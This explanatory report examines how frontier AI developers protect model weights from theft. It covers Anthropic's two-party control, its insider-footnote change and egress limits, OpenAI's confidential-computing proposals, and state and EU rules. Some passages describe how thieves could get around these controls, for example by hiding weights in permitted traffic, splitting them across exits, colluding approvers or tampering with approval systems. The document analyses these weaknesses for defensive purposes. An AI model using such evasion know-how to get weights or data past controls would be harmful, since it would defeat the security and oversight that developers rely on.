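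Transformer and Wang and colleagues also disagree about whether OpenAI's reward programme covered issues with its models. Transformer reported that it excluded them. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks on the same commitment, saying the company had expanded the programme to include them. They cite OpenAI's own 2023 announcement, which predates Transformer's article. One of them must have misread the programme or used a looser definition. Errors of this kind would be harder to catch in assessments of weight security, because outsiders can see much less of it than of a public reward programme.

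Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told Transformer that the field would eventually need "external assessments with teeth". Others defended the commitments as a fast and flexible first step, which seems fair for July 2023.

### What became law

The companies meant the commitments to last until regulations covering the same issues came into force. The White House fact sheet announcing the commitments, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, said that the administration would develop an executive order and pursue legislation. Ee and O'Brien wondered at the outset whether the commitments would help or hinder regulation.

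The October 2023 executive order directed developers of the very largest models to tell the government who held their weights and what physical and digital measures protected them. Developers would have made these disclosures in confidence, which would have avoided much of the problem of publishing secrets. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and Congress had passed no replacement by the end of that year.

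California has since made part of the third commitment a legal duty. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use cybersecurity to prevent insiders or outsiders from altering or transferring unreleased weights without permission. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

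The statute doesn't say how strong the security must be, so a developer could in principle describe modest defences and comply by maintaining them. But it would have to describe its defences, and a false account would carry a legal risk that the White House promise never carried. The developer may redact details to protect its security or trade secrets if it explains the nature of what it removed, as far as it safely can, and keeps the full version for five years.

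SB 53 is weaker on telling the public about a theft. It requires developers to report certain serious incidents to the state, but a theft of model weights qualifies only if it leads to death or injury. A developer would probably not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied a model and quietly used it.

New York's RAISE Act originally had more demanding language. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 called for developers to set out reasonable technical, administrative and physical protections against unauthorised access, including by sophisticated attackers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027.

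The European Union goes furthest in requiring security itself. Since August 2025, Article 55 of its AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. "Adequate" is about as vague as "appropriately secure", but an accompanying code of practice from July 2025 is more specific. Providers that choose to follow the code to show that they comply with the Act must state which attackers their defences are meant to withstand, including insiders and non-state outside groups, and adopt measures to match. The code exempts a model if a more capable one is already free to download, since a thief would then gain little by stealing it.

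Companies that follow the code report on their security to the EU's AI Office and have to publish summaries at most. The five companies that had earned points for weight security, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, all signed it in 2025. Meta refused to sign, but the Act's own requirement still applies to its most capable models.

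## What did Anthropic propose in 2023, and has it built it?

On 25 July 2023, the day Dario Amodei testified to the Senate, Anthropic published a post on how developers should protect their models from theft. Its main proposal was two-party control, which requires a second person to approve each request for access to a sensitive system. In May 2025 the company reported that it had two-party control in place for its model weights, among more than 100 new controls. Outsiders cannot check how well these controls work. Eight days before announcing them, Anthropic narrowed the range of employees they had to stop.

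### The July 2023 post

In *Frontier Model Security* (2023), Anthropic said that frontier models matter so much to national security that developers must protect them far better than companies normally protect commercial technology. It proposed two-party control for every system involved in developing, training, hosting or deploying these models. It compared the rule to a vault that takes two people with two keys to open, and noted that drug makers, food producers and financial firms already have several people review sensitive steps.

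Large technology companies also used the rule to protect against both the most advanced attackers and their own staff. Anthropic added that even a young AI company without a large firm's resources could adopt it. In the post, Anthropic was therefore asking the whole AI industry to adopt an old idea.

Anthropic's second proposal was to apply two existing software standards to AI models. The Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), which NIST publishes, is a set of practices for writing software safely, such as reviewing code and controlling who can change it. Supply Chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a scheme for proving where software came from. The system that builds the software attaches a signed record of the source code and tools it used, and a machine can check the signature before running the software.

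Anthropic argued that producing and deploying a model is "almost identical" to building and deploying software, so software standards should mostly apply to models too. Together, these standards would create a chain of custody linking each deployed model to the company that developed it. If an attacker replaced the weights with a doctored version, that version would not match the model's signature.

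This helps much more against tampering than against theft. A thief can use copied weights without a valid signature, and the original file on the company's servers still passes every check. The standards do make theft harder indirectly, because attackers can reach the weights by slipping malicious code into software the company trusts.

Anthropic also encouraged NIST to extend the SSDF to model development. NIST published a companion document for generative AI in July 2024, after President Biden's 2023 executive order had told it to write one.

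In the post, Anthropic made fairly mild requests of government. It suggested that many of the measures could start as voluntary arrangements, and that in the near term the government could require its AI and cloud suppliers to use two-party control and secure development practices. A 2021 executive order on cybersecurity had already led to federal purchasing rules based on the SSDF, and software companies then spent heavily on meeting them to keep their contracts. Because most frontier developers rent machines from American cloud providers, Anthropic expected purchasing rules to work almost like regulation of the whole market, and to arrive sooner. It said regulation itself "may be appropriate" in time, a milder position than Amodei took in the Senate.

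Anthropic also wanted the government to treat AI developers somewhat like critical infrastructure, the label for sectors, such as banking, that a country can't function without. It suggested making frontier AI a special part of the existing information technology sector. Companies and agencies could then share information about well-funded attackers, and a developer might learn of an intrusion at a rival before the same group targeted it.

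Anthropic wrote that it "is implementing" two-party controls, SSDF, SLSA and other good practices, but gave no dates. In *Security controls including securing model weights*, its response to the British government, the company called itself a "consistent advocate" of stronger controls and referred readers to the July post for details.

### How two-party control works

Suppose that a model has started giving garbled answers on one group of machines, and an engineer needs to look at those machines to find out why. Under two-party control, her request goes through five steps:

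1. She starts with no access. Neither she nor anyone else has a standing right to log in to machines that hold the weights.
2. She asks for access to particular machines and states her reason. She confirms her identity with a physical security key, a small device that she plugs into or taps on her computer.
3. A colleague reads the request and approves or refuses it.
4. If the colleague approves, the system gives her the narrowest permission that will do the job, for perhaps two hours. The permission then expires without anyone having to remember to cancel it.
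5. The system logs who asked, why, who approved and when, so that the security team can look for odd patterns.

The rule also has to require a second person to review changes to the program that checks approvals and to the code that runs on the machines with the weights. Otherwise, the engineer could get around the login approval by changing either one.

Two-party control works well against a lone employee who has no good reason to touch the weights, because a colleague would have to approve the request. It also works well against a hacker who has stolen one person's password, because the hacker lacks the physical key and the colleague's approval, and the account has no useful access for most of the day.

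In Sella Nevo's example of 50 employees with full access, the chance that at least one would leak the weights is about 64 per cent. If a theft takes two people, the chance that the group includes at least two willing thieves is about 26 per cent, and they would still have to find each other and agree to do it. Requiring two people helps less if a foreign intelligence service is recruiting several people at the same company.

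Two people who work together can defeat the rule, especially if an employee can choose who approves her requests. The rule can also fail through carelessness, because someone who receives twenty reasonable requests a day from colleagues she likes may start approving them without reading them. An attacker who takes over the approval system can grant himself access, and the few people who run that system need closer monitoring than anyone else.

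It is harder to stop an engineer who has a legitimate reason for access but plans to misuse it. Her colleague can judge whether the machines need fixing, but not what else she intends to do during her two hours. The company then depends on its other defences, such as limits on what she can copy and alarms that go off if she tries to exceed them.

### From the post to the policy

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets protections, including security measures, for each of the company's AI safety levels. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay a release if it could not meet the requirements for the next level in time.

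For the third level, ASL-3, the first version of the policy called for hardened defences against non-state attackers and some defence against states. It also required multi-party controls as part of the insider-threat programme. Anthropic said it would publish a fuller list of measures after RAND released its study of weight security, which came out in May 2024.

In October 2023, Anthropic published a list of security measures it planned to take. The list is still on the company's log of changes to the policy, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), where Anthropic calls it a "non-binding" description of its plans. It includes multi-party authorization for access to weights, mandatory review of production code, tools that let researchers work without direct access to the weights, office sweeps for listening devices, and fake model weights as bait for intruders.

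Anthropic wrote that many of these measures were already in place but did not say which. So 15 months after it said it was implementing two-party control, an outsider still couldn't tell whether it had finished.

The October 2024 version of the policy also replaced the earlier descriptions of measures with a general requirement that Anthropic must be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", followed by a list of attackers. The new standard was less specific about the defences and more specific about whom they had to stop. This is arguably better, because a company can install everything on a list and still be vulnerable to theft, and a fixed list may tie it to measures that turn out to be a waste of effort. But a standard based on attackers is harder for outsiders to apply, because they would have to attack the company or trust someone who had.

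### What Anthropic reported in May 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied the ASL-3 standard for the first time. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) presents this as a precaution. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help someone with basic scientific training to make biological or similar weapons, though the company had not established this.

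The two-party control it describes closely matches the 2023 proposal. An employee who needs access to model weights must use a physical security key, give a justification, and get a second party's authorization at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. This is probably the clearest case of Anthropic building what it had proposed, about 22 months after the proposal.

The published account is narrower than the 2023 proposal, however. Anthropic had wanted the rule to cover all systems involved in making and running frontier models, but in 2025 it described the rule as applying to access to the weights. It also reported extra reviews for some changes to its most sensitive code, with designated teams responsible for critical parts. Claude helps with routine reviews, mainly of less sensitive files and of small updates to changes that a reviewer has already approved. This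 saves time, but it means an AI model does part of the second reviewer's work.

Anthropic also reported a build process that uses SLSA to verify signatures, and a security programme that incorporates the SSDF. It had installed software on staff computers to block any program not on an approved list, which should stop much of the malicious software that an employee might open by accident.

Anthropic considered the egress limit on the networks that hold the weights the most unusual control. If the cap is one megabyte a second and the weights fill one terabyte, copying them out takes about 11.6 days, compared with 22 hours at 100 megabits a second. A thief might stay hidden for a day, but would find it much harder to keep an unusual stream of data flowing undetected for more than a week.

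But some data has to leave. A chatbot might send each user about 400 bytes of text a second, so 2,500 simultaneous conversations would fill the one-megabyte allowance. A company with millions of users needs a much higher cap, or separate caps for separate groups of machines. The thief can then try to hide the file in the permitted traffic or send pieces of it through several exits at once. The thief can also shrink the file by rounding the weights to fewer digits, which makes the model somewhat worse.

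Anthropic called its egress limits "preliminary". It expected them to become low enough "over time" to make undetected theft very difficult, which implies that they weren't low enough yet. Work on the limits had already forced Anthropic to find out how data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect intruders. Anthropic added that it might eventually have to keep the weights on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside.

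The standard covers some attackers and leaves out others:

| Attackers the ASL-3 standard covers | Attackers it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers and organised cybercrime groups | State programmes that specifically target Anthropic |
| Terrorist organisations | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources and the ability to build new attacks on unknown software flaws |
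| Corporate espionage teams | Insiders working for a state |
| State programmes using broad, untargeted techniques | Insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights |
| Insiders without such access | |

The right-hand column leaves out a Chinese operation aimed at Anthropic, the danger Amodei had described two months earlier. The reason is that ASL-3 was triggered by the danger that the model could help amateurs make weapons, and a capable state doesn't need that help. But the standard's goal is considerably less ambitious than Amodei's statement that "the models won't be stolen".

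ASL-3 is roughly comparable to RAND's SL3 for outside attackers, but unlike SL3, it doesn't cover employees with access. The match is loose because Anthropic didn't claim any RAND level.

Anthropic acknowledged that its first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect". It wrote that outside auditors had made important suggestions for improving the initial design, and that it was still reducing the number of "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. An exception exempts somebody from a rule, so the number of exceptions to two-party control matters a great deal, but Anthropic did not publish that number or the audits.

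Anthropic also noted that many of its measures were standard practice at other companies. Using such measures is good engineering, but in 2023 Anthropic had called for protection far beyond standard practice for commercial technology.

### The footnote about insiders

Anthropic amended the standard's footnote on insiders on 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3. It had previously committed to controls that would "mitigate most insider risk", except from "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Under the amended footnote, it commits to mitigating only "basic insider risk", and the exception covers insiders who are either sophisticated or compromised by a state.

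"Sophisticated" here describes an insider's access rather than their skill. A sophisticated insider has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or can request temporary access. All other insiders are basic. A skilled hacker in the sales department would therefore be basic, while a new engineer who can request access would be sophisticated.

Two-party control applies most directly to people who request temporary access. Anthropic built this control, then removed those people from the group its security had to protect against. The control may still stop many of them, but after 14 May the policy didn't require Anthropic to show that it would.

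Anthropic called this a "minor revision" in its log. According to critics of the change, the company reasoned that stolen weights add little to the risk of amateurs making weapons, and that the dangers of a model able to do a junior researcher's job don't depend on theft. The critics replied that a thief with other motives, such as money, could still spread a stolen model widely. They also pointed out that the ASL-3 standard has to protect every later model until one is dangerous enough to need the next level.

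Another objection is that a company that can't stop its own engineers may not be able to stop outside criminals, whom the standard still covers. Criminals often get into a company by taking over an employee's account. But a gang impersonating an engineer lacks her physical key and her knowledge of the office, and a colleague may notice that the impostor is asking for something strange. Two-party control helps more against an impostor than against the real engineer, which is probably the best defence of the new wording.

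The timing of the change caused more suspicion than its wording. The policy required ASL-3 security as soon as Anthropic could not rule out that a model needed it. If the company had reached that point with Opus 4 before it changed the footnote on 14 May, and its defences met only the new standard, it was in breach until the change.

One possible innocent explanation is that Anthropic met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep. Another is that it reached its conclusion about the model only after the change. Anthropic has not published enough to show which is true. It did publish the amendment with a marked-up comparison of the old and new text, and outsiders might not have noticed the change otherwise.

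"Minor" still seems the wrong word. The old exception covered a handful of spies at most. The size of the new one depends on how many employees can request access. Anthropic didn't disclose that number, but at a company that trains and runs models, those employees could be a large share of the technical staff.

### People who work for the cloud providers

Customers can use Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose data centres therefore hold copies of the weights. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there that this put Anthropic in breach of its policy. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, reasoned in three steps:

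- The policy covers theft by "corporate espionage teams", and makes no exception for teams at companies that host Claude.
- If a senior executive at one of those companies ordered a theft, the team could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines, for example by altering access logs or redirecting a copy of the model to a different machine.
- A competent team with that much access could extract the weights.

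Habryka put the chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6 per cent, and compared the scandal it would cause to the one over Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. He complained that Anthropic had promised something it wasn't doing, but he did not think its choice of hosts was especially reckless.

Jason Clinton, by then Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied under the post that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss specific partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton then sent him a brief message saying that the May amendment on sophisticated insiders dealt with the concern.

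Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic also replied that the amendment put Habryka's scenario out of scope. He thought it natural to count people at a partner company as insiders if they have authorized access, and cited the definition of an insider threat from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. He doubted that the cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners. At this level of capability, he worried mainly about individual terrorists and small groups, and he thought that stopping most opportunistic thieves was enough to contain that threat.

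The argument then moved to the meaning of "access", which the footnote defines in terms of "systems that process model weights". Under that wording, many people who run data centres might count as sophisticated insiders. Habryka estimated that the exception could cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, rather than the 50 to 100 that readers of the policy had expected. Karnofsky answered that he had been thinking of people with authorized access to the weights themselves, and that he did not expect thousands of people at the partners to have it. He wasn't sure why the policy was worded differently.

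His narrower reading of the exception makes the standard harder for Anthropic to meet, because the company must then be highly protected against technicians and executives who can reach the machines but don't have authorized access to the weights. Karnofsky said his impression was that Anthropic did have this protection, but that he did not know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' security.

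Whether he is right depends on the hardware. One commenter pointed to Nitro, the system Amazon's cloud servers run on. Amazon designed it so that none of its staff can read a customer's data, and the security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps in that claim. Habryka answered that attackers with physical access to machines have a long history of breaking into them. He also cited a paper on confidential computing in which Anthropic had set out what stronger protection would take, and inferred that ordinary data centres didn't yet provide it.

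Habryka has the better case on the wording, because the footnote is attached to the words "internal employees", and few readers would guess that this includes executives at Google. Neither side gave much evidence on the facts. Habryka had no evidence of a weakness at any particular site, and Anthropic asked readers to take its word. Anthropic had said in its May report that outside partners must have equivalent controls, including insider-threat protections and approval for access, but it did not say how it checks them.

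Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version of the policy. He had also come to think that putting so much detail in it was a bad idea, since it is hard to know years ahead which details will matter.

### What version 3 of the policy requires

The next major version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, is much less specific. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for GovAI, explains that the old policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put the required protections in place. The new one separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

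Anthropic's stated reason is that the risk to society depends on all developers. If a careful company pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones determine the pace of development. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps this structure.

Anthropic's own plan for models that could help amateurs make chemical or biological weapons is to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. On security, Anthropic mentions "a number of noteworthy security controls" and reserves the right to change the specifics as long as the result is at least as robust. The main text no longer lists the attackers the defences must stop, so the argument over who counts as an insider remains unresolved and critics have less text to hold the company to.

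Anthropic proposes stronger security in its recommendations for the industry. It recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, the first level aimed at leading state hackers, for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, or that could automate AI research. For models that could automate AI research, it also recommends insider controls that would constrain even a company's chief executive and its most privileged engineers. These recommendations are far tougher than ASL-3, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own. It has promised to stay in line with them only in certain cases where it is confident its competitors are doing the same.

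Anthropic has also become more specific about regulation, which the 2023 post had left for later. Its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of proposals for lawmakers published in June 2026, defines the unauthorized removal of a covered model's weights as a "critical safety incident" even if nobody is hurt. This definition goes further than California's SB 53.

Since version 3.0, Anthropic has put its detailed security plans in a separate document, the *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026). It sets public targets that the company grades itself on and can change. The main security target is to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. Anthropic has redacted parts of the public version to avoid helping attackers. Another target, for January 2027, is to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI systems search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders, including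 other AI systems. This monitoring would cover the engineers whom the 2025 footnote left out.

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its earlier targets, records that in February 2026 the company listed several ambitious security projects it might start. One was a trial of a system in which all work with its models, including internal research and training, would go through a software interface instead of using the raw weights. Anthropic chose two other projects. It had included researcher tools without direct access to weights in its plans in October 2024, but at least some of its work evidently still used the raw weights 16 months later.

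The first was a small-scale model of what its work would look like on isolated networks. In May 2026 Anthropic moved the deadline for the initial analysis from 15 May to 30 September to focus on more immediate improvements. It also said early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive.

By October, Anthropic had built prototype environments and measured how much working in them would reduce productivity, but had done little on the physical security meant to accompany them. It now plans to run models for users in isolated environments "in the near future".

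The second project was a way to verify that a model's output comes from a particular set of weights, which would reveal whether an attacker had secretly altered them. It resembles the chain of custody that Anthropic proposed in 2023. A prototype now runs on the systems that serve customers. Anthropic also signs all the model output that passes between its internal systems, and the signatures have so far caught one harmless glitch.

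## What did OpenAI propose in 2024, and has it built it?

On 3 May 2024, OpenAI proposed six measures for protecting advanced AI systems. The most ambitious was to keep a model's weights encrypted until they are inside the chip that runs them. Suppliers now sell hardware that can do this for large models, but OpenAI did not claim to run its own models this way in any of its security posts and papers from 2024 and 2025. It did say it already had more ordinary controls, including a rule that several people must approve access to the weights. Outside firms have tested some of its defences, but OpenAI's posts include none of the results.

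### The six measures

OpenAI wrote in *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* that the measures would add to existing good practice and that achieving them would take "research, investment, and commitment". Most of the measures also depended on other companies.

| Measure | What OpenAI wanted | Who would mostly have to supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted computing for AI chips | Chips that prove their identity and keep weights encrypted until use | Chip makers |
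| Network and tenant isolation | Systems that can work cut off from the internet, with barriers against other cloud customers and the cloud company's staff | Cloud companies and OpenAI |
| Data-centre security | Fortified sites, bans on carrying storage devices in or out, two-person rules, research into remote kill switches | Data-centre operators |
| AI-specific audits | Security standards written for AI systems, to add to the general ones | Standards bodies and auditors |
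| AI for defence | Models that help security teams find and answer attacks | OpenAI and other developers |
| Resilience and research | Overlapping controls, and attempts to defeat the other measures | OpenAI and outside researchers |

AI for defence was the only proposal for which OpenAI described work it was already doing. It was using its models to search security records too large for human analysts to review. It set no deadlines for the other proposals, so the post is better evidence of what OpenAI thought good security would look like than of how secure the company was. OpenAI would not be breaking a promise if a chip maker were late, but it buys enough computing power to influence what its suppliers build.

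### Following the weights into the chip

On an ordinary server, anyone who controls the machine can read decrypted weights from its memory. Confidential computing decrypts the weights inside a sealed part of the hardware that even the server's owner can't read.

Suppose that a developer wants to run a model on a rented server with Nvidia's AI chips. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing*, documentation from Nvidia, and a study by Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, together describe how the weights would get there:

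1. The developer encrypts the weights file and stores it on the cloud company's disks. It keeps the key elsewhere, in a key service that it controls.
2. The server starts a confidential virtual machine, which is a walled-off computer within the computer. The main processor encrypts this machine's memory with a key that neither the cloud company's staff nor its software has. The AI chip starts in a matching protected mode.
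3. Both chips produce an attestation, a signed proof that they are genuine. The main processor's proof includes a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded. The AI chip's signature derives from a unique secret that Nvidia burned into it at the factory.
4. The key service checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software. If everything matches, it sends the key to the confidential virtual machine. A fake chip or an altered program gets nothing.
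5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory, then encrypts them again for the short trip across the server's wiring to the AI chip.
6. The AI chip decrypts the weights in a protected region of its own memory and uses them to answer questions. Hardware firewalls stop the rest of the server from reading that region.

In the sequence above, the key goes to a virtual machine on the main processor, so the weights are only as safe as that processor. OpenAI hoped to go further by encrypting weights for particular AI chips or groups of chips, so that only an authorized company's chips could decrypt them. It also wanted users to be able to encrypt a question on their own device so that only the chip answering it could decrypt it.

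### Which thieves this stops

A thief who copies the file from storage gets encrypted data and no key. A cloud engineer who can log in to the server, or a hacker who has stolen that engineer's password, can start and stop the virtual machine but cannot read its memory. Confidential computing is most useful against these attackers, who are a major concern for a developer that rents its machines.

This protection does much less against someone who controls which software is allowed to run. Attestation proves that a server is running the expected program, but that program may be unsafe. An employee who can add to the approved list could approve a program that writes the weights to an ordinary disk. A hacker who finds a flaw in an approved program may also be able to read the weights from inside the sealed machine.

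A developer can reduce these risks by letting very few people change the list and requiring a second person to approve each change. Confidential computing therefore doesn't replace two-party control, but it reduces the number of people who need close watching, which may no longer include technicians who only replace broken servers.

Some thieves could attack the hardware itself. Gu and colleagues, who work at IBM Research and Ohio State University, note that Nvidia's design does not aim to stop someone who opens the chip package and probes the connections inside. This is difficult and will often destroy the chip. That would put off most criminals, but a state that badly wanted the weights could accept losing some chips.

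Other copies of the weights need their own protection. The *Confidential Inference Paper*, by Anthropic and the security firm Irregular, covers models only while they are answering questions. It explicitly excludes insecure backups, for example.

### Whether the hardware is ready

OpenAI acknowledged in May 2024 that confidential computing for AI chips was "still nascent". It wrote that many large language models would need better hardware and software to use it, and that success was "far from given". Security flaws had already been found in confidential computing on ordinary processors, and OpenAI expected AI chips to have some too.

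The technology was still immature more than a year later. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (September 2025), Nvidia's H100 was the only AI chip with this protection in wide use. The H100 did not encrypt its main memory or the direct links between chips. A model too big for one chip therefore had to send its data through the host server, which is slower. Only Microsoft's and Google's clouds offered the H100 in confidential mode, and no cloud offered its successor, the B100, that way. OpenAI's largest models need many chips, so this hardware did not suit them well.

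Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips encrypt their memory and the links between them, and Nvidia supports confidential computing on up to eight of them together. Eight B200 chips have about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory, enough for many large models. VentureBeat reported that the Vera Rubin system, which Nvidia announced in January 2026, extends the protection to a rack of 72 AI chips. By 2026, suppliers had mostly solved the problem of protecting large models in use.

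It is harder to say how secure the systems are. Gu and colleagues studied Nvidia's H100 and found that most of the design was secret, so they had to work out what its parts did from patents, the published portions of Nvidia's software, and the messages passing between components. They reported the weaknesses they found to Nvidia. They also stressed that security depends heavily on the virtual machine, which handles the weights before the AI chip does. Researchers have found a number of flaws in both Intel's and AMD's technology for protecting these machines, and an attacker who breaks into one can undo the AI chip's protection too. These findings support OpenAI's 2024 warning.

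### The cost in speed

Confidential computing also slows a model down, and estimates of how much vary widely. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Mozilla researchers Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested a single H100 with two fairly small open models. In confidential mode, the server produced 15 per cent fewer tokens per second with one model and 17.5 per cent fewer with the other. (They report these losses as 17.7 and 21.1 per cent because they divide by the lower, confidential figure.) Answers took 22 and 28 per cent longer to begin. The researchers suggest reserving 15 to 25 per cent more capacity as a starting point.

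Asad and Grunseid (2026) found in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that the loss depends heavily on software. A server's main processor sends the AI chip a stream of instructions, and in confidential mode each instruction crosses an encrypted channel, which adds about 0.012 milliseconds. When they ran a small open model with vLLM, a common program for serving models, the processor sent about 185 instructions each time the model produced its next round of tokens. Together, these delays added about 2.2 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5, and accounted for nearly all of the measured slowdown. Output fell by a third, from 1,772 tokens a second to 1,179.

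A developer can avoid most of this loss by bundling the instructions in advance, so that the processor sends far fewer of them. Asad and Grunseid tested a model with 229 billion weights in confidential mode and found that, with well-tuned software, it lost about 1.5 per cent of its speed on four chips and 3 per cent on eight. Nvidia claims that its systems can reach 98 per cent of normal speed. Both sources have an interest in reporting small losses, since Asad and Grunseid work for a company called Confidential.ai. But Asad and Grunseid published their setup and also reported losses of 30 to 40 per cent with untuned software.

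Training slows down more because the chips constantly exchange data over the encrypted links. Asad and Grunseid measured a 10 to 13 per cent loss of speed on eight chips. If the same loss applied to a training run like GPT-4's, which reportedly cost $78 million, it would add around $10 million. That figure is a guess, because frontier training uses thousands of chips in many servers, and they did not measure traffic between servers. Still, the loss of speed no longer seems a good reason to leave weights unprotected while a model answers questions.

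### Who uses it

Several companies now run models with some form of confidential computing, but mainly to protect their users' privacy. Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells to businesses, offers a service called Model Vault Encrypted. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, the service runs in a confidential virtual machine that the cloud operator can't read. Cohere's *Security Model* sets the goal that nobody involved, including Cohere, can read a customer's questions or the answers.

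*Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a December 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, lists similar services from Apple, Google and Meta. Services that keep customers' questions private can also protect weights, but the company may still have less protected copies of the same model elsewhere. Nvidia has published a design aimed more directly at protecting weights. It would let a developer install a model on a customer's machines without the customer being able to copy it.

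Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* introduced a paper, written with Irregular, on improving the security of both model weights and user data. Irregular described the contents as design principles and security considerations, so the paper does not show that Claude uses confidential inference.

There is less evidence about OpenAI. The LessWrong post gave a roughly 70 per cent chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic would launch a private service of this kind by mid-2027, which implies that neither had done so by the end of 2025. OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Hardware Platform Security Architect* asks for someone to align new hardware with the company's "trusted computing and cryptographic requirements". OpenAI evidently had such requirements, but the advertisement doesn't show that any of its machines met them.

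Buying chips from several makers may make it harder for OpenAI to build what it proposed. elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* notes that support for confidential computing varies between chip makers, and that in October 2025 OpenAI announced deals with Broadcom and AMD to supplement its Nvidia chips. If OpenAI loads the same weights onto several kinds of chip, a thief can steal them from whichever kind is least protected. But Broadcom is helping OpenAI make its own chips, so OpenAI can now build some of what it asked of suppliers in 2024 into its own designs.

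### Keeping out the internet and the cloud company

OpenAI preferred what it called flexible isolation to an air gap, the usual advice for protecting very sensitive systems. It called "airgap" an "underspecified term" because a chatbot has to receive questions from outside and engineers have to manage the machines. Under flexible isolation, systems doing the most sensitive work would be able to run without the internet, and administrators would reach them through a separate, carefully designed network. OpenAI accepted that this approach would not suit tools that have to go online.

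Cloud companies rent machines to many customers, known as tenants, and use software to keep their data apart. OpenAI also wanted this isolation to stop an attacker who broke into one tenant's account from reaching another tenant's weights. It wrote that weights "must not be accessible" to unauthorized cloud engineers or data-centre technicians, or to anyone who had recruited these workers or stolen their passwords. Oliver Habryka raised the same danger about Anthropic's cloud partners 18 months later.

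This was mostly a demand on Microsoft, whose cloud, Azure, OpenAI used for its research. The word "unauthorized" matters because Microsoft also had OpenAI's weights by agreement and presumably allowed some staff to work with them. OpenAI did not say how many staff were authorized, or how it would find out if Microsoft failed to keep other employees out.

### What OpenAI said it had built

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, published on 5 June 2024, is a better guide to the company's actual defences. It describes the computers that OpenAI used to develop new models.

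OpenAI researchers who need access to the storage that holds model weights must request it through a program called AccessManager. More than one person must approve the request, and the permission expires unless someone renews it. This is much like the two-party control that Anthropic proposed in 2023. Anthropic reported having such a control for its own weights nearly a year after OpenAI did, though it may have had it earlier. At OpenAI, several people must also approve changes to the code that runs the research computers.

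AccessManager uses GPT-4 to suggest which permission an employee should request. Employees who can't find the right one tend to ask for a broader one, and anyone who later takes over their account gets that extra access too. Human approvers can catch a bad suggestion.

OpenAI also connected its storage to its research systems through private network links, which reduced the storage's exposure to the public internet. The research systems could send data outside only to addresses on an approved list, whereas Anthropic's egress limit caps outgoing data. A thief who could send data to an approved address, such as an online service OpenAI relied on, might get a large file past OpenAI's list but run into a cap like Anthropic's. OpenAI did not mention a cap, though it withheld details of how it detects intruders.

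OpenAI begins the post's section on protecting weights by saying the measures "may include" these controls, but elsewhere in the post it states most of them without hedging. More importantly, it sometimes considered exceptions "vital" for research and made up for them with other controls. As with Anthropic, outsiders don't know how many exceptions there were.

The post also covers only the machines used for research. ChatGPT ran on other machines that needed model weights too, and OpenAI did not describe their defences in comparable detail. OpenAI also did not describe a programme for detecting insider threats.

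### Tests, audits and rewards

OpenAI said in June 2024 that a leading security consultancy, which it did not name, had tried to break into its research systems. In March 2025, it said in *Security on the Path to AGI* that a firm called SpecterOps was running continuous simulated attacks on its office, cloud and production systems. Outsiders have checked some of OpenAI's defences, but the public doesn't know whether they reached the model weights or whether OpenAI asked them to try.

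OpenAI's formal audits provide little evidence about how well it protects its weights. Its security page displays badges for several general standards, including SOC 2, under which an auditor examines a company's security controls, and ISO 27001, which covers how a company manages information security. It also lists a "Level One" entry in a cloud security scheme, which is a self-assessment. These help business customers judge whether OpenAI looks after their data. In 2024 OpenAI called protecting weights a "bespoke security problem" that would need customized standards, and said it was still evaluating what to use.

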